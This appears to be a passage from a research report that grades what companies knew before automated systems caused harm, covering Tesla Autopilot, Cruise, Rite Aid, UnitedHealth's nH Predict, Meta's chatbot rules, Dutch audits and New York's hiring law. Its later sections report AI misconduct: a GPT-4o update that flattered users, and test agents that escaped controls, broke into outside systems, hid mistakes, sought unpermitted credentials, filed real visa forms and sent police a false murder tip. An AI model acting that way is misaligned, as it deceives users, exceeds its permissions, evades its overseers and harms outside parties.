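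The award is uncertain evidence of what Tesla knew. In another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court decided in February 2025 that the evidence did not show that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its features were likely to cause death or serious injury. The court called the features "state-of-the-art". The Benavides judge replied that *Banner* was decided at an earlier stage and on a thinner record. The Benavides jury may also have been punishing Tesla for something other than the design. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, there were suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. Deleting data would be a separate fault and would not prove what the company knew when it chose its safeguards.

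Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone was to blame. He told the police that he had looked down for his phone, and later agreed that driving safely was his job. Tesla also points out that NHTSA rejected the NTSB's recommendations in 2020. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Investigators sometimes clear the system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas crash in which the driver had fully pressed the accelerator.

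Tesla's original decision to release Autopilot is coded "undetermined" because none of this evidence shows what its managers expected at the time. Its decision to continue without the restrictions after 2017 is coded "accepted tradeoff", grade A, subject to the appeal. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed since 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. If the managers believed this on poor evidence, "misjudged risk" would be the better code, but such a belief is hard to reconcile with the jury's award.

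The effect of any reversal on the grade would depend on its grounds. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys general want the court either to throw out the verdict or to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $130 million. A smaller award would leave the finding about Tesla's conduct intact, but a ruling that there was not enough evidence of recklessness would remove the basis for grade A. The main remaining evidence of what Tesla knew would then be the unanswered recommendations, the manual and Tesla's 2021 warning to investors that it expected further fatal accidents. That evidence would support at most a B.

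In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to drivers. Tesla acknowledged in its filing that the existing controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, but the recall did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that NHTSA doubted whether the remedy had worked, because Tesla had since reported 20 more crashes. The code assigned above does not cover this later decision, which needs its own evidence because Tesla might have misjudged how well the new warnings would work.

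### Cruise's collision and its account of it

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran her over. The software wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet while she was still underneath.

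Cruise could have programmed its cars to stay where they were after hitting a person until someone had checked. City officials had complained about driverless cars blocking the road, and pulling over avoided that. However, no public finding establishes whether Cruise had considered that someone might be trapped under the car when it moved, so it is undetermined whether the launch decision reflected ignorance or a knowingly accepted tradeoff.

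The company certainly knew about the danger by the next morning. A January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Cruise kept its cars on the road for another three weeks, until California suspended its permits. In its recall notice that November, it estimated that a similar collision might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the fleet drove a million miles in those three weeks, the chance of a repeat was roughly 1 to 10 per cent. We code Cruise's continued operation as an accepted tradeoff, grade B. It may have been defensible, but Cruise published the estimate only afterwards, and we don't know what its leaders believed in October.

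Cruise staff played regulators a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging, and a poor internet connection kept some officials from seeing all of it. The company's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone. Cruise nevertheless admitted in November 2024 that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

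The false report proves only that employees knew about the dragging after it happened, not that Cruise knew its cars were dangerous when it launched them. Someone surprised by an accident may have just as strong a motive to hide it as someone who expected it.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The system compared customers' faces with a database of people whom staff had linked to shoplifting or other trouble. When it found a match, it alerted employees, who might follow the customer, search them or call the police. In a December 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that employees had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian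 neighbourhoods.

According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, although one supplier had expressly refused in its contract to guarantee accuracy. Rite Aid could have tested the system, rejected blurred photographs and counted false alarms. By not doing so, it saved staff time and got a larger database of suspects, which it hoped would reduce theft.

The most useful evidence for coding the launch is an internal presentation that argued for expanding the programme after a trial. The only risk it listed was "media attention and customer acceptance", so the launch is coded as unawareness, grade B. The code is uncertain because people who want to expand a project may leave out risks they know about.

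Rite Aid's continued use of the system is coded as deliberate ignorance, but only at grade C. The FTC alleged that customers had complained about false accusations, and that the system had once generated more than 900 alerts for one person in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to California. Nobody could have visited all those shops in that time, so Rite Aid had good reason to measure the error rate, but it allegedly never did so regularly. The company settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security. It said that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops that had ended before the FTC began investigating. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had discouraged employees from telling customers about the system. This may have delayed complaints, but it does not show that managers knew about the errors.

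### What the investigations add

| Case | Launch | Continuation | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Misjudged risk (A) | None | None found |
| Tesla | Undetermined | Accepted tradeoff (A, under appeal) | Alleged (C) |
| Cruise | Undetermined | Accepted tradeoff (B) | Admitted (B) |
| Rite Aid | Unawareness (B) | Deliberate ignorance (C) | Alleged (C) |

Only one of the four launches led to an official finding about what the company had recognised, and that finding was of a misjudgment. Investigators were much better at establishing which precautions had been available. The one-second braking pause in Tempe was an engineering setting that no news report or securities filing would have disclosed. NHTSA could compare Tesla with its rivals because it had the power to demand information from them too. The FTC obtained Rite Aid's alert records, which showed a pattern that no single customer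 could have seen.

Repairs made after an accident show roughly how difficult the precaution was, but they can mislead someone classifying the case as ignorance or an accepted tradeoff. Uber's engineers solved the radar problem within nine months once it became urgent, but that doesn't mean anyone knew beforehand how much depended on it.

### Safer than what it replaces?

Companies often answer such findings by arguing that a system with known faults may still be safer than the people it replaces. This argument is serious because, if driverless cars kill half as many people per mile as human drivers, delaying them until they are perfect means more deaths. Musk made a strong version of it when he said that about half a million people would have been saved if everybody had had Autopilot.

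The argument hardly applies to Uber's car, which was not carrying passengers and replaced no one's journey. Every mile it drove added risk, with the aim of building a better system later. To justify that risk, Uber would have had to show that running more test cars with one operator each would produce a safer product soon enough for the benefit to outweigh the extra danger.

The available figures cannot establish whether Autopilot makes driving safer. NHTSA found that Tesla largely received data only on crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. Tesla's published crash rates generally use the same measure for driving with and without Autopilot, so the omission does not necessarily favour either. But drivers tend to use Autopilot on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile anyway. NHTSA's crash counts do not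 prove that Autopilot is more dangerous, either. Costello reported that NHTSA warns against using them to compare manufacturers' safety, because they are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the distance they travel.

Even a fair comparison with human driving would not be enough to defend leaving out a safeguard. Suppose that a group of cars drives 800 million miles on highways and 200 million on other roads, with these invented numbers of serious crashes:

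| | Highways | Other roads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving everywhere | 64 | 24 | 88 |
| Driver assistance everywhere | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Driver assistance on highways only | 32 | 24 | 56 |

The manufacturer could truthfully say that its system reduced crashes by 9 per cent, but allowing it on unsuitable roads would still cause 24 crashes that a simple restriction would prevent. Musk's claim was about the difference between the first and second rows, while the NTSB's recommendation to Tesla was about the difference between the second and third.

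Tesla could measure both differences with a randomized trial. Because it updates its cars remotely, it could restrict Autopilot to suitable roads in a random half of them and compare all serious crashes in the two groups, including those during manual driving. The comparison would also show whether drivers frustrated by the restriction became careless in some other way.

A small fleet cannot drive enough miles to show that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars were no worse. Cruise had driven about five million miles without a human driver. That was enough to compare less serious collisions, and in September 2023 the company published figures showing fewer of them than among human ride-hailing drivers.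 But a fleet with fewer collisions on average can still cause a new kind of harm. Engineers from the firm Exponent, who analysed the October collision for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

Rite Aid could have made a similar argument, since security guards also accuse innocent people, sometimes because of their race. It could have tested this fairly by introducing the cameras in randomly chosen shops and comparing thefts and wrongful accusations there with those in the other shops. Rite Aid had eight years and hundreds of shops to do this, but it did not even regularly count its system's false matches.

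## Lawsuits and company accounts of chatbots, insurers and agents

Official investigators have published little about what the makers of chatbots and AI agents knew before their products did harm, or what insurers knew about the programs that help them handle claims. Most of the evidence comes from court complaints, in which plaintiffs tend to portray the company as having known everything, and from companies' accounts of their own failures, in which they tend to portray themselves as surprised.

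### Why plaintiffs allege knowledge and companies report surprise

Plaintiffs' lawyers write a complaint before they can demand the defendant's internal documents, so they often have to guess what managers knew. They have good reason to allege that managers knew of the risk, because punitive damages, which made up most of the award against Tesla, usually require knowledge or something close to it. Alleging knowledge also helps them justify later demands for internal documents. Judges deciding whether to dismiss a suit early on assume that the alleged facts are true, as in the Michigan case, so an allegation that survives this stage is no better supported than it was before.

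Companies have the opposite incentive, to understate what they knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report of what engineers knew helps prevent future incidents but is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. AI developers may have a further reason to report surprise, since unexpected behavior makes a model sound powerful. The few companies that publish an account are probably not typical.

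Such statements prove little on their own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that plaintiffs allege knowledge in 95 per cent of suits against companies that knew and in 80 per cent of suits against companies that didn't. If the chance that a company knew was 50 per cent before the allegation, it is only 54 per cent after. A company's claim of surprise would be similarly weak evidence if ignorant companies almost always made it and companies that knew usually did too.

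A company's account can still contain useful admissions. If a company writes that its testers had doubts but that nobody could have predicted the outcome, only the statement about the testers deserves a grade B, because the rest is a defence rather than an admission.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, sells Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the public insurance for older people. The plans cover nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The company's subsidiary naviHealth built a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar people in a database of six million and estimates how much of this care the patient will need.

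*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

Lokken's estate and other patients allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that UnitedHealth overrode doctors' decisions using a model that it knew "has a 90% error rate". They say it kept using the model because only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If true, this would be a clear case of a knowingly accepted tradeoff.

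The plaintiffs base the 90 per cent figure on appeals, alleging that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed. They allege this "upon information and belief", a legal formula for something that plaintiffs believe but cannot yet prove. The figure leaves out patients who did not appeal and patients whose care UnitedHealth approved, so it does not measure how often the program is wrong. If an insurer refused care to 100 patients out of 1,000, every refusal could be wrong while the program was right about the other 900.

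Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, and r the share of those appeals that succeed. If every appeal reached the right result, so that denials were wrong when patients won and right when they lost, the share of all denials that were wrong must lie between

a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

With the complaint's figures, that range runs from 0.2 per cent to almost 100 per cent. The appeal rate is also doubtful, because the plaintiffs took it from a study of Affordable Care Act plans, a different insurance market. According to Potter, patients across Medicare Advantage appealed about 12 per cent of refused requests for advance approval in 2023 and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. With those figures, the range is roughly 10 to 98 per cent. Even the lower limit might be too high, because some appeals succeed only after a doctor sends in missing paperwork.

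A high reversal rate would still have given UnitedHealth a good reason to check the denials that nobody appealed. Doctors could have reviewed a random sample of 400, which would have measured the error rate to within about five percentage points. If the company avoided such a check, it was deliberately ignorant, but if it did the check, got a bad result and carried on, it accepted a tradeoff. An insurer has little financial reason to check because, by Potter's figures, it ends up paying for about 10 of every 100 denied claims and saves money on the other 90, whether or not those denials were right.

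In its court papers, UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors, not AI, make coverage decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, report a narrower denial, that the tool served as a clinical guide but never determined coverage. The narrower denial implies that staff saw the tool's estimates, so it matters how free they were to depart from them.

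Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the program's projection. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, the projection would have determined the length of nearly every stay, but staff would have had much more room to depart from it if the target applied to an average across thousands of patients.

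The lawsuit may end without establishing whether anyone at UnitedHealth knew how often the program was wrong. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts, and the judge wrote that the court need only review the insurance documents to resolve both. UnitedHealth's policies stated that its clinical staff and physicians decide what care a patient receives, so the plaintiffs could win by showing that a program made the decisions.

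The internal documents may be more revealing than the verdict. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the papers in six of seven disputed categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The plaintiffs have since argued that customers overpaid for plans that promised human review (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wanted to respond with a doctrine that limits claims over prices filed with a regulator, and on 1 September the court let it amend its answer (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 under the magistrate judge's May timetable (Elkins, *Scheduling Order*, 2026), though that date may have moved.

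UnitedHealth's launch of the program counts as undetermined because no public evidence shows what the company expected at the time. Its continued use of the program counts as an accepted tradeoff at grade C, meaning that the classification rests only on the plaintiffs' allegations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

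Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards those that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained to please users may learn to agree too much.

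The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable test results. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

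The launch counts as misjudged risk, grade B. OpenAI admits that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and that it was already researching emotional reliance, so it knew about this kind of harm. It gave the danger too little weight because it relied on tests that could not detect it. The A/B test was especially misleading because users who enjoyed the flattery would have counted as satisfied.

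*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day, and that this counted in favour of releasing it. If managers understood that flattery was bringing people back, they accepted a tradeoff. OpenAI did not say in its account that they understood this, and a press report alone would support only a C. OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly that there is no continuation decision to code.

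### What the later lawsuits allege about OpenAI

The best-known lawsuit over GPT-4o concerns its original release in May 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, took his own life on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The April update came two weeks later, so it cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' complaint, filed that August, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o ahead of a rival product from Google.

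In October 2025 the parents amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards on conversations about self-harm, which moved the accusation from recklessness towards intentional misconduct. Seven more lawsuits in November alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. It said that he had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that GPT-4o had gone through thorough mental-health testing before its release. The testing claim could also count against OpenAI, because if it tested for such harm, it had identified the risk. What the tests showed remains an open question.

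The Raines also allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm. If it did, OpenAI could have found out about the messages, but the flags, like the lockouts in Tesla's records, do not show that any decision-maker had seen them.

State governments have since sued too. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. In many states, a company can break consumer protection law by making a false statement it believes, so even a victory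 for the attorneys general might not establish whether OpenAI knew its claims were false.

The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 counts as an accepted tradeoff, grade C, because the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI went ahead despite warnings in order to beat a competitor.

### Meta's rules for chatbots talking to minors

Meta had written down some of its intentions, which plaintiffs usually have to infer from a company's conduct. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out for staff what the company's chatbots could say. The document permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

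Meta admitted that the document was authentic. In its defence, it said that the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It also said that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. The defence is hard to reconcile with the approvals, although the people who approved the document may not have read every example in its more than 200 pages.

The decision to adopt the rules counts as an accepted tradeoff, grade B. Whoever drew a line between permitted and forbidden sexual language about children had plainly considered the subject. They also did not need to estimate how likely such conversations were, because the rules allowed them. This coding applies only if the harm is the conversation itself. If the harm is psychological damage to a child, the document does not show how likely its writers thought that was, and they may have misjudged it.

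Later court papers suggest that Meta knew of the risks. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in its lawsuit against the company. In the messages, child-safety staff objected to romantic chatbots in early 2024. The state alleged that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected tighter limits. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to mislead. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. But the trial was about the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict does not establish what managers knew when they approved the chatbot rules.

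Meta had also received a public warning in April 2025, four months before the Reuters report, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would have sexual conversations with users registered as minors. Meta restricted sexual role-play for those accounts but left the passage on romantic conversations in place until August. It's unclear whether anyone reviewed the passage in the meantime, so Meta's keeping it can't be classified as either ignorance or a knowing tradeoff.

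### Agents that did things nobody had asked for

Chatbots mostly harm people through what they write. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software and websites, can also act on other people's systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their intended controls and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a model-sharing website. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic then published accounts of more incidents, most of them from training or testing.

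In September 2026 OpenAI reported six incidents in which models concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, posted files publicly or communicated between environments that were supposed to be separate. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, date the earliest to October 2025. OpenAI added four more in October 2026, which brought its list to 19. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, all four happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three until August or September. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic of this kind, which implies that some had gone unmonitored.

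Two of the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 involved its models dealing with public authorities. In one, a model was supposed to complete a practice version of a US government form. When that version failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer reports that the government processed none of them.

On 18 July, another model sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved killing, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police had treated the tip as spam, but they criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

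These delays show that the companies missed particular events, but not that they had failed to anticipate events of that kind, which is what matters for the coding. Anthropic had barred the model that sent the tip from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive. It had not ruled out filling in forms, as Bot Mutiny reports in *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Despite that gap, someone who writes such a list has realised that an agent acting on real websites might do damage.

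Both companies had also published research on the general danger. Sheahan (2026) wrote in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, posted on an OpenAI blog in January, that "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear once people use a model in the real world. Anthropic's alignment researchers had studied agents that pursue their own aims against a user's instructions, and had found models taking harmful actions in invented scenarios. Neither publication predicted a visa application or a police tip, but a deployer only needs to predict a kind of harm specific enough to guard against. Unauthorised action by an agent under test on a real outside system is specific enough, because a company can guard against it by cutting the connection to the internet, as both companies did after the incidents.

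Both companies' decisions to run these tests with the controls then in place therefore count as misjudged risk, grade B. OpenAI came close to saying so when Kai Chen, a research lead there, told Fried and Sabin that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected and that it could also change some things internally. The first explanation is more flattering to OpenAI than the second. Fried and Sabin also report that many security experts say basic security controls could have prevented many of the incidents.

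In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed some earlier incidents in which three models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. It had told the models that they were in a closed simulation, but it said a configuration error had connected them to the internet, as Fox Business reported in *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. In a statement quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic also argued that it tests models before release "precisely because we don't yet know" what they can do. That is a fair defence of testing, but the same uncertainty is also a reason to check that the test environment is closed.

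It remains unclear whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a company involved in the tests, noticed unusual activity before 23 July. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic this in a letter and said the company's previous reply had not addressed the question. If staff saw such activity and nobody looked into it, the case could be coded as deliberate ignorance.

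The decisions to continue are harder to code. By August both companies had credible warning from their own earlier incidents. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI quarantined the model at the centre of the Hugging Face breach and held back its largest planned training run. It still recorded another incident on 6 October. Some of Anthropic's visa applications date from August, so at least one of its tests still had live internet access that month. Either company may have judged the remaining tests safe or thought them worth the risk. Neither has published a risk estimate from that period, so both decisions are coded as undetermined.

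Most of these incidents did little harm, and outsiders might never have heard of some of them if the companies had kept quiet. Counting them alongside the deaths and lost care alleged in the lawsuits would misrepresent how much harm comes from misjudgment.

### The codes without untested allegations

| Decision | Code on all the evidence | Code without untested allegations |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, launch | Undetermined | Undetermined |
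| nH Predict, continuation | Accepted tradeoff (C) | Undetermined |
| GPT-4o, release of May 2024 | Accepted tradeoff (C) | Undetermined |
| GPT-4o, update of April 2025 | Misjudged risk (B) | Misjudged risk (B) |
| Meta's chatbot rules, adoption | Accepted tradeoff (B) | Accepted tradeoff (B) |
| Meta's chatbot rules, continuation | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| OpenAI's agent tests, launch | Misjudged risk (B) | Misjudged risk (B) |
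| OpenAI's agent tests, continuation | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Anthropic's agent tests, launch | Misjudged risk (B) | Misjudged risk (B) |
| Anthropic's agent tests, continuation | Undetermined | Undetermined |

When all the evidence is counted, six decisions have a definite code, and three of them are accepted tradeoffs. Without the untested allegations, four decisions have a definite code, and only Meta's is an accepted tradeoff. The share of accepted tradeoffs falls from half to a quarter solely because the coder trusts plaintiffs less.

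The lower figure is not neutral, because classifying three of the decisions as misjudgments relies largely on what the companies wrote about themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that they had discussed or guarded against the kind of harm that occurred, which rules out unawareness. But the evidence that they underestimated the risk, rather than accepted it, comes mostly from their own explanations. A coder who distrusted those explanations as much as the plaintiffs' allegations would mark all three decisions as undetermined, leaving Meta's rules as the only decision with a definite code.

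## Audits of organisations that use AI

Almost all the cases so far came to light because a system had hurt someone or embarrassed its owner. Auditors instead check every organisation or system on a list, whether or not anyone has complained. Audits can therefore show what share of the deployers they checked had never examined the risks, a figure that incident databases and inquiries lack.

Auditors mostly check whether a documented assessment exists. The share of systems without one does not measure the share whose deployers were unaware of the danger, because a deployer may have considered the danger without documenting it, or documented an assessment of a different danger. Most of these findings also involve no documented harm, so they add no cases to the coded set.

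### Dutch government agencies

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) tested nine algorithms at nine organisations against a list of basic requirements. Three met every requirement and six failed at least one. The Court had picked algorithms with a large impact and a high risk of irresponsible use, so the two-thirds failure rate cannot be generalised to the whole government.

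Some organisations failed to check how their algorithms performed. The National Office for Identity Data used an algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs but could not verify the judgments itself, which the Court warned could lead to discrimination. The office had outsourced the algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what, so each side could easily assume that the other had checked. The police did not check for bias in their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecast where and when incidents were likely. The Court did not say in either case whether officials had considered discrimination and dismissed it or had never considered it.

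The Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). According to the government's answers to parliamentary questions, published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the police had concluded that the law on police data did not require an impact assessment for this system. The government also said that the Court had applied the wrong law. So the police did not do the assessment because they had decided it was not required, rather than through oversight.

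That settles a legal question but leaves open whether the forecasts were biased. After May 2022 the police had an official warning that they had not checked for bias. They have since dropped the system. The newspaper NRC described this as a quiet retreat, and its article led to further questions, which were answered in March 2026 (Tweede Kamer, 2026). If the police kept using the system after the warning without checking it, that decision would fit deliberate ignorance.

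In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a much broader review, *Focus on AI in central government*. The Court asked 70 government organisations, chosen for their impact on citizens and businesses, to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the past five years. They reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in use and 167 were on trial. Most of the rest had ended.

For each system the Court asked whether the organisation had made a documented assessment of the risks. The full report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), published under the Court's Dutch name, gives the answers for the 287 systems in use or on trial:

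| Risk assessment | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 132 | 46% |
| Not made | 81 | 28% |
| Organisation did not know | 74 | 26% |

The share without an assessment was therefore between 28 and 54 per cent, if the organisations answered correctly. The Court did not verify the answers or review the assessments.

Some organisations said that a trial was at too early a stage to assess the risks, and that they would do so once they knew what data the system would use. Others said that a system used only public information or no personal data. The second explanation is a judgment about risk made without an assessment, and a program that uses only public information can still send inspectors to the wrong business.

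Organisations that had assessed their systems may also have missed the relevant harm. In most cases they had assessed privacy, and some had done only a quick scan or written a business case. A privacy assessment covers whether an agency may hold people's income data, but may not cover how often the agency will wrongly accuse them of fraud.

Many organisations also lacked the information needed to estimate the probability of harm. For 42 of the 120 systems in use (35 per cent), they did not know whether the system was performing as expected, sometimes because they had set no goals for it. A few were not sure whether they were using a kind of AI that the AI Act prohibits. One worried that ordinary software from a supplier might contain AI it did not know about and so could not assess.

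The Netherlands Court of Audit suspected that agencies were also underrating risks. They had placed 155 of the 287 systems in the AI Act's lowest risk class and only 30 in the high-risk class, which carries strict requirements. The Court's *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024) says there "might be an incentive to downplay" the classifications. Ewout Irrgang of the Court put it more strongly to a broadcaster: "There is a drive not to classify AI systems as risky" (DutchNews, 2024). But the Court did not show that any agency had downgraded a system on purpose. It found that three organisations had put systems for comparing fingerprints into three different classes, but all three may have been right, since the class depends on what the system is used for.

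The gap extends beyond AI. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dutch central government entered the cloud ill-prepared* (2025), the government had not made the mandatory risk assessments for two-thirds of its main cloud services. When members of parliament asked about the missing AI assessments, the government answered that suitable instruments already existed and that the AI Act would make assessment compulsory for high-risk systems, according to a Tweede Kamer document. The cloud findings suggest that a legal duty may not be enough to ensure that assessments are made.

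Inspections can sometimes give more direct evidence of harm than a survey of documents. DutchNews' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (February 2026) reported that justice ministry inspectors had found errors in the algorithms the service used to assess whether prisoners were likely to reoffend. The errors show that the risk of harm was real, but not whether anyone at the service knew about them.

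### New York City's hiring law

Private employers seldom allow auditors to examine them, but New York City has tried to make them publish audits of their own. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to software that screens people for jobs or promotion. *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the two main duties. Employers may use the software only if it has had a "bias audit" within the past year, and they must tell candidates about the software. They must also post the audit's results on their websites.

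The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If the software passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. By a convention in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and a reason to look more closely. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

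For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports (5 per cent) and 13 notices to candidates (3 per cent). The share with an audit was also 5 per cent among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city. A later count by Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 reports as of early November 2024, and audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500.

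These figures do not show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders cannot tell whether the law applied. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The table condenses these reasons and the evidence that could distinguish them.

| Why no audit is visible | What the employer knows | Evidence that would show it |
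|---|---|---|
| It does not use such software | Nothing to code | Purchase records, suppliers' client lists |
| It has not heard of the law | Perhaps the bias, but not the duty | No trace of the law in legal or personnel files |
| It believes its software is outside the law | The duty, but perhaps not the bias | A dated legal memo, records of how recruiters used the scores |
| It is still waiting for an auditor | That it has not yet measured the bias | Correspondence with auditors |
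| It has an audit and is withholding it | The measured bias | The audit report and the invoice for it |
| It has posted the audit where few would find it | The measured bias | The web page and its date |

Knowing about the law is different from knowing about the risk. An employer may be well aware that its software favours men without ever having heard of Local Law 144. Another may have paid for careful legal advice on whether the law applies but never measured whether its software is biased.

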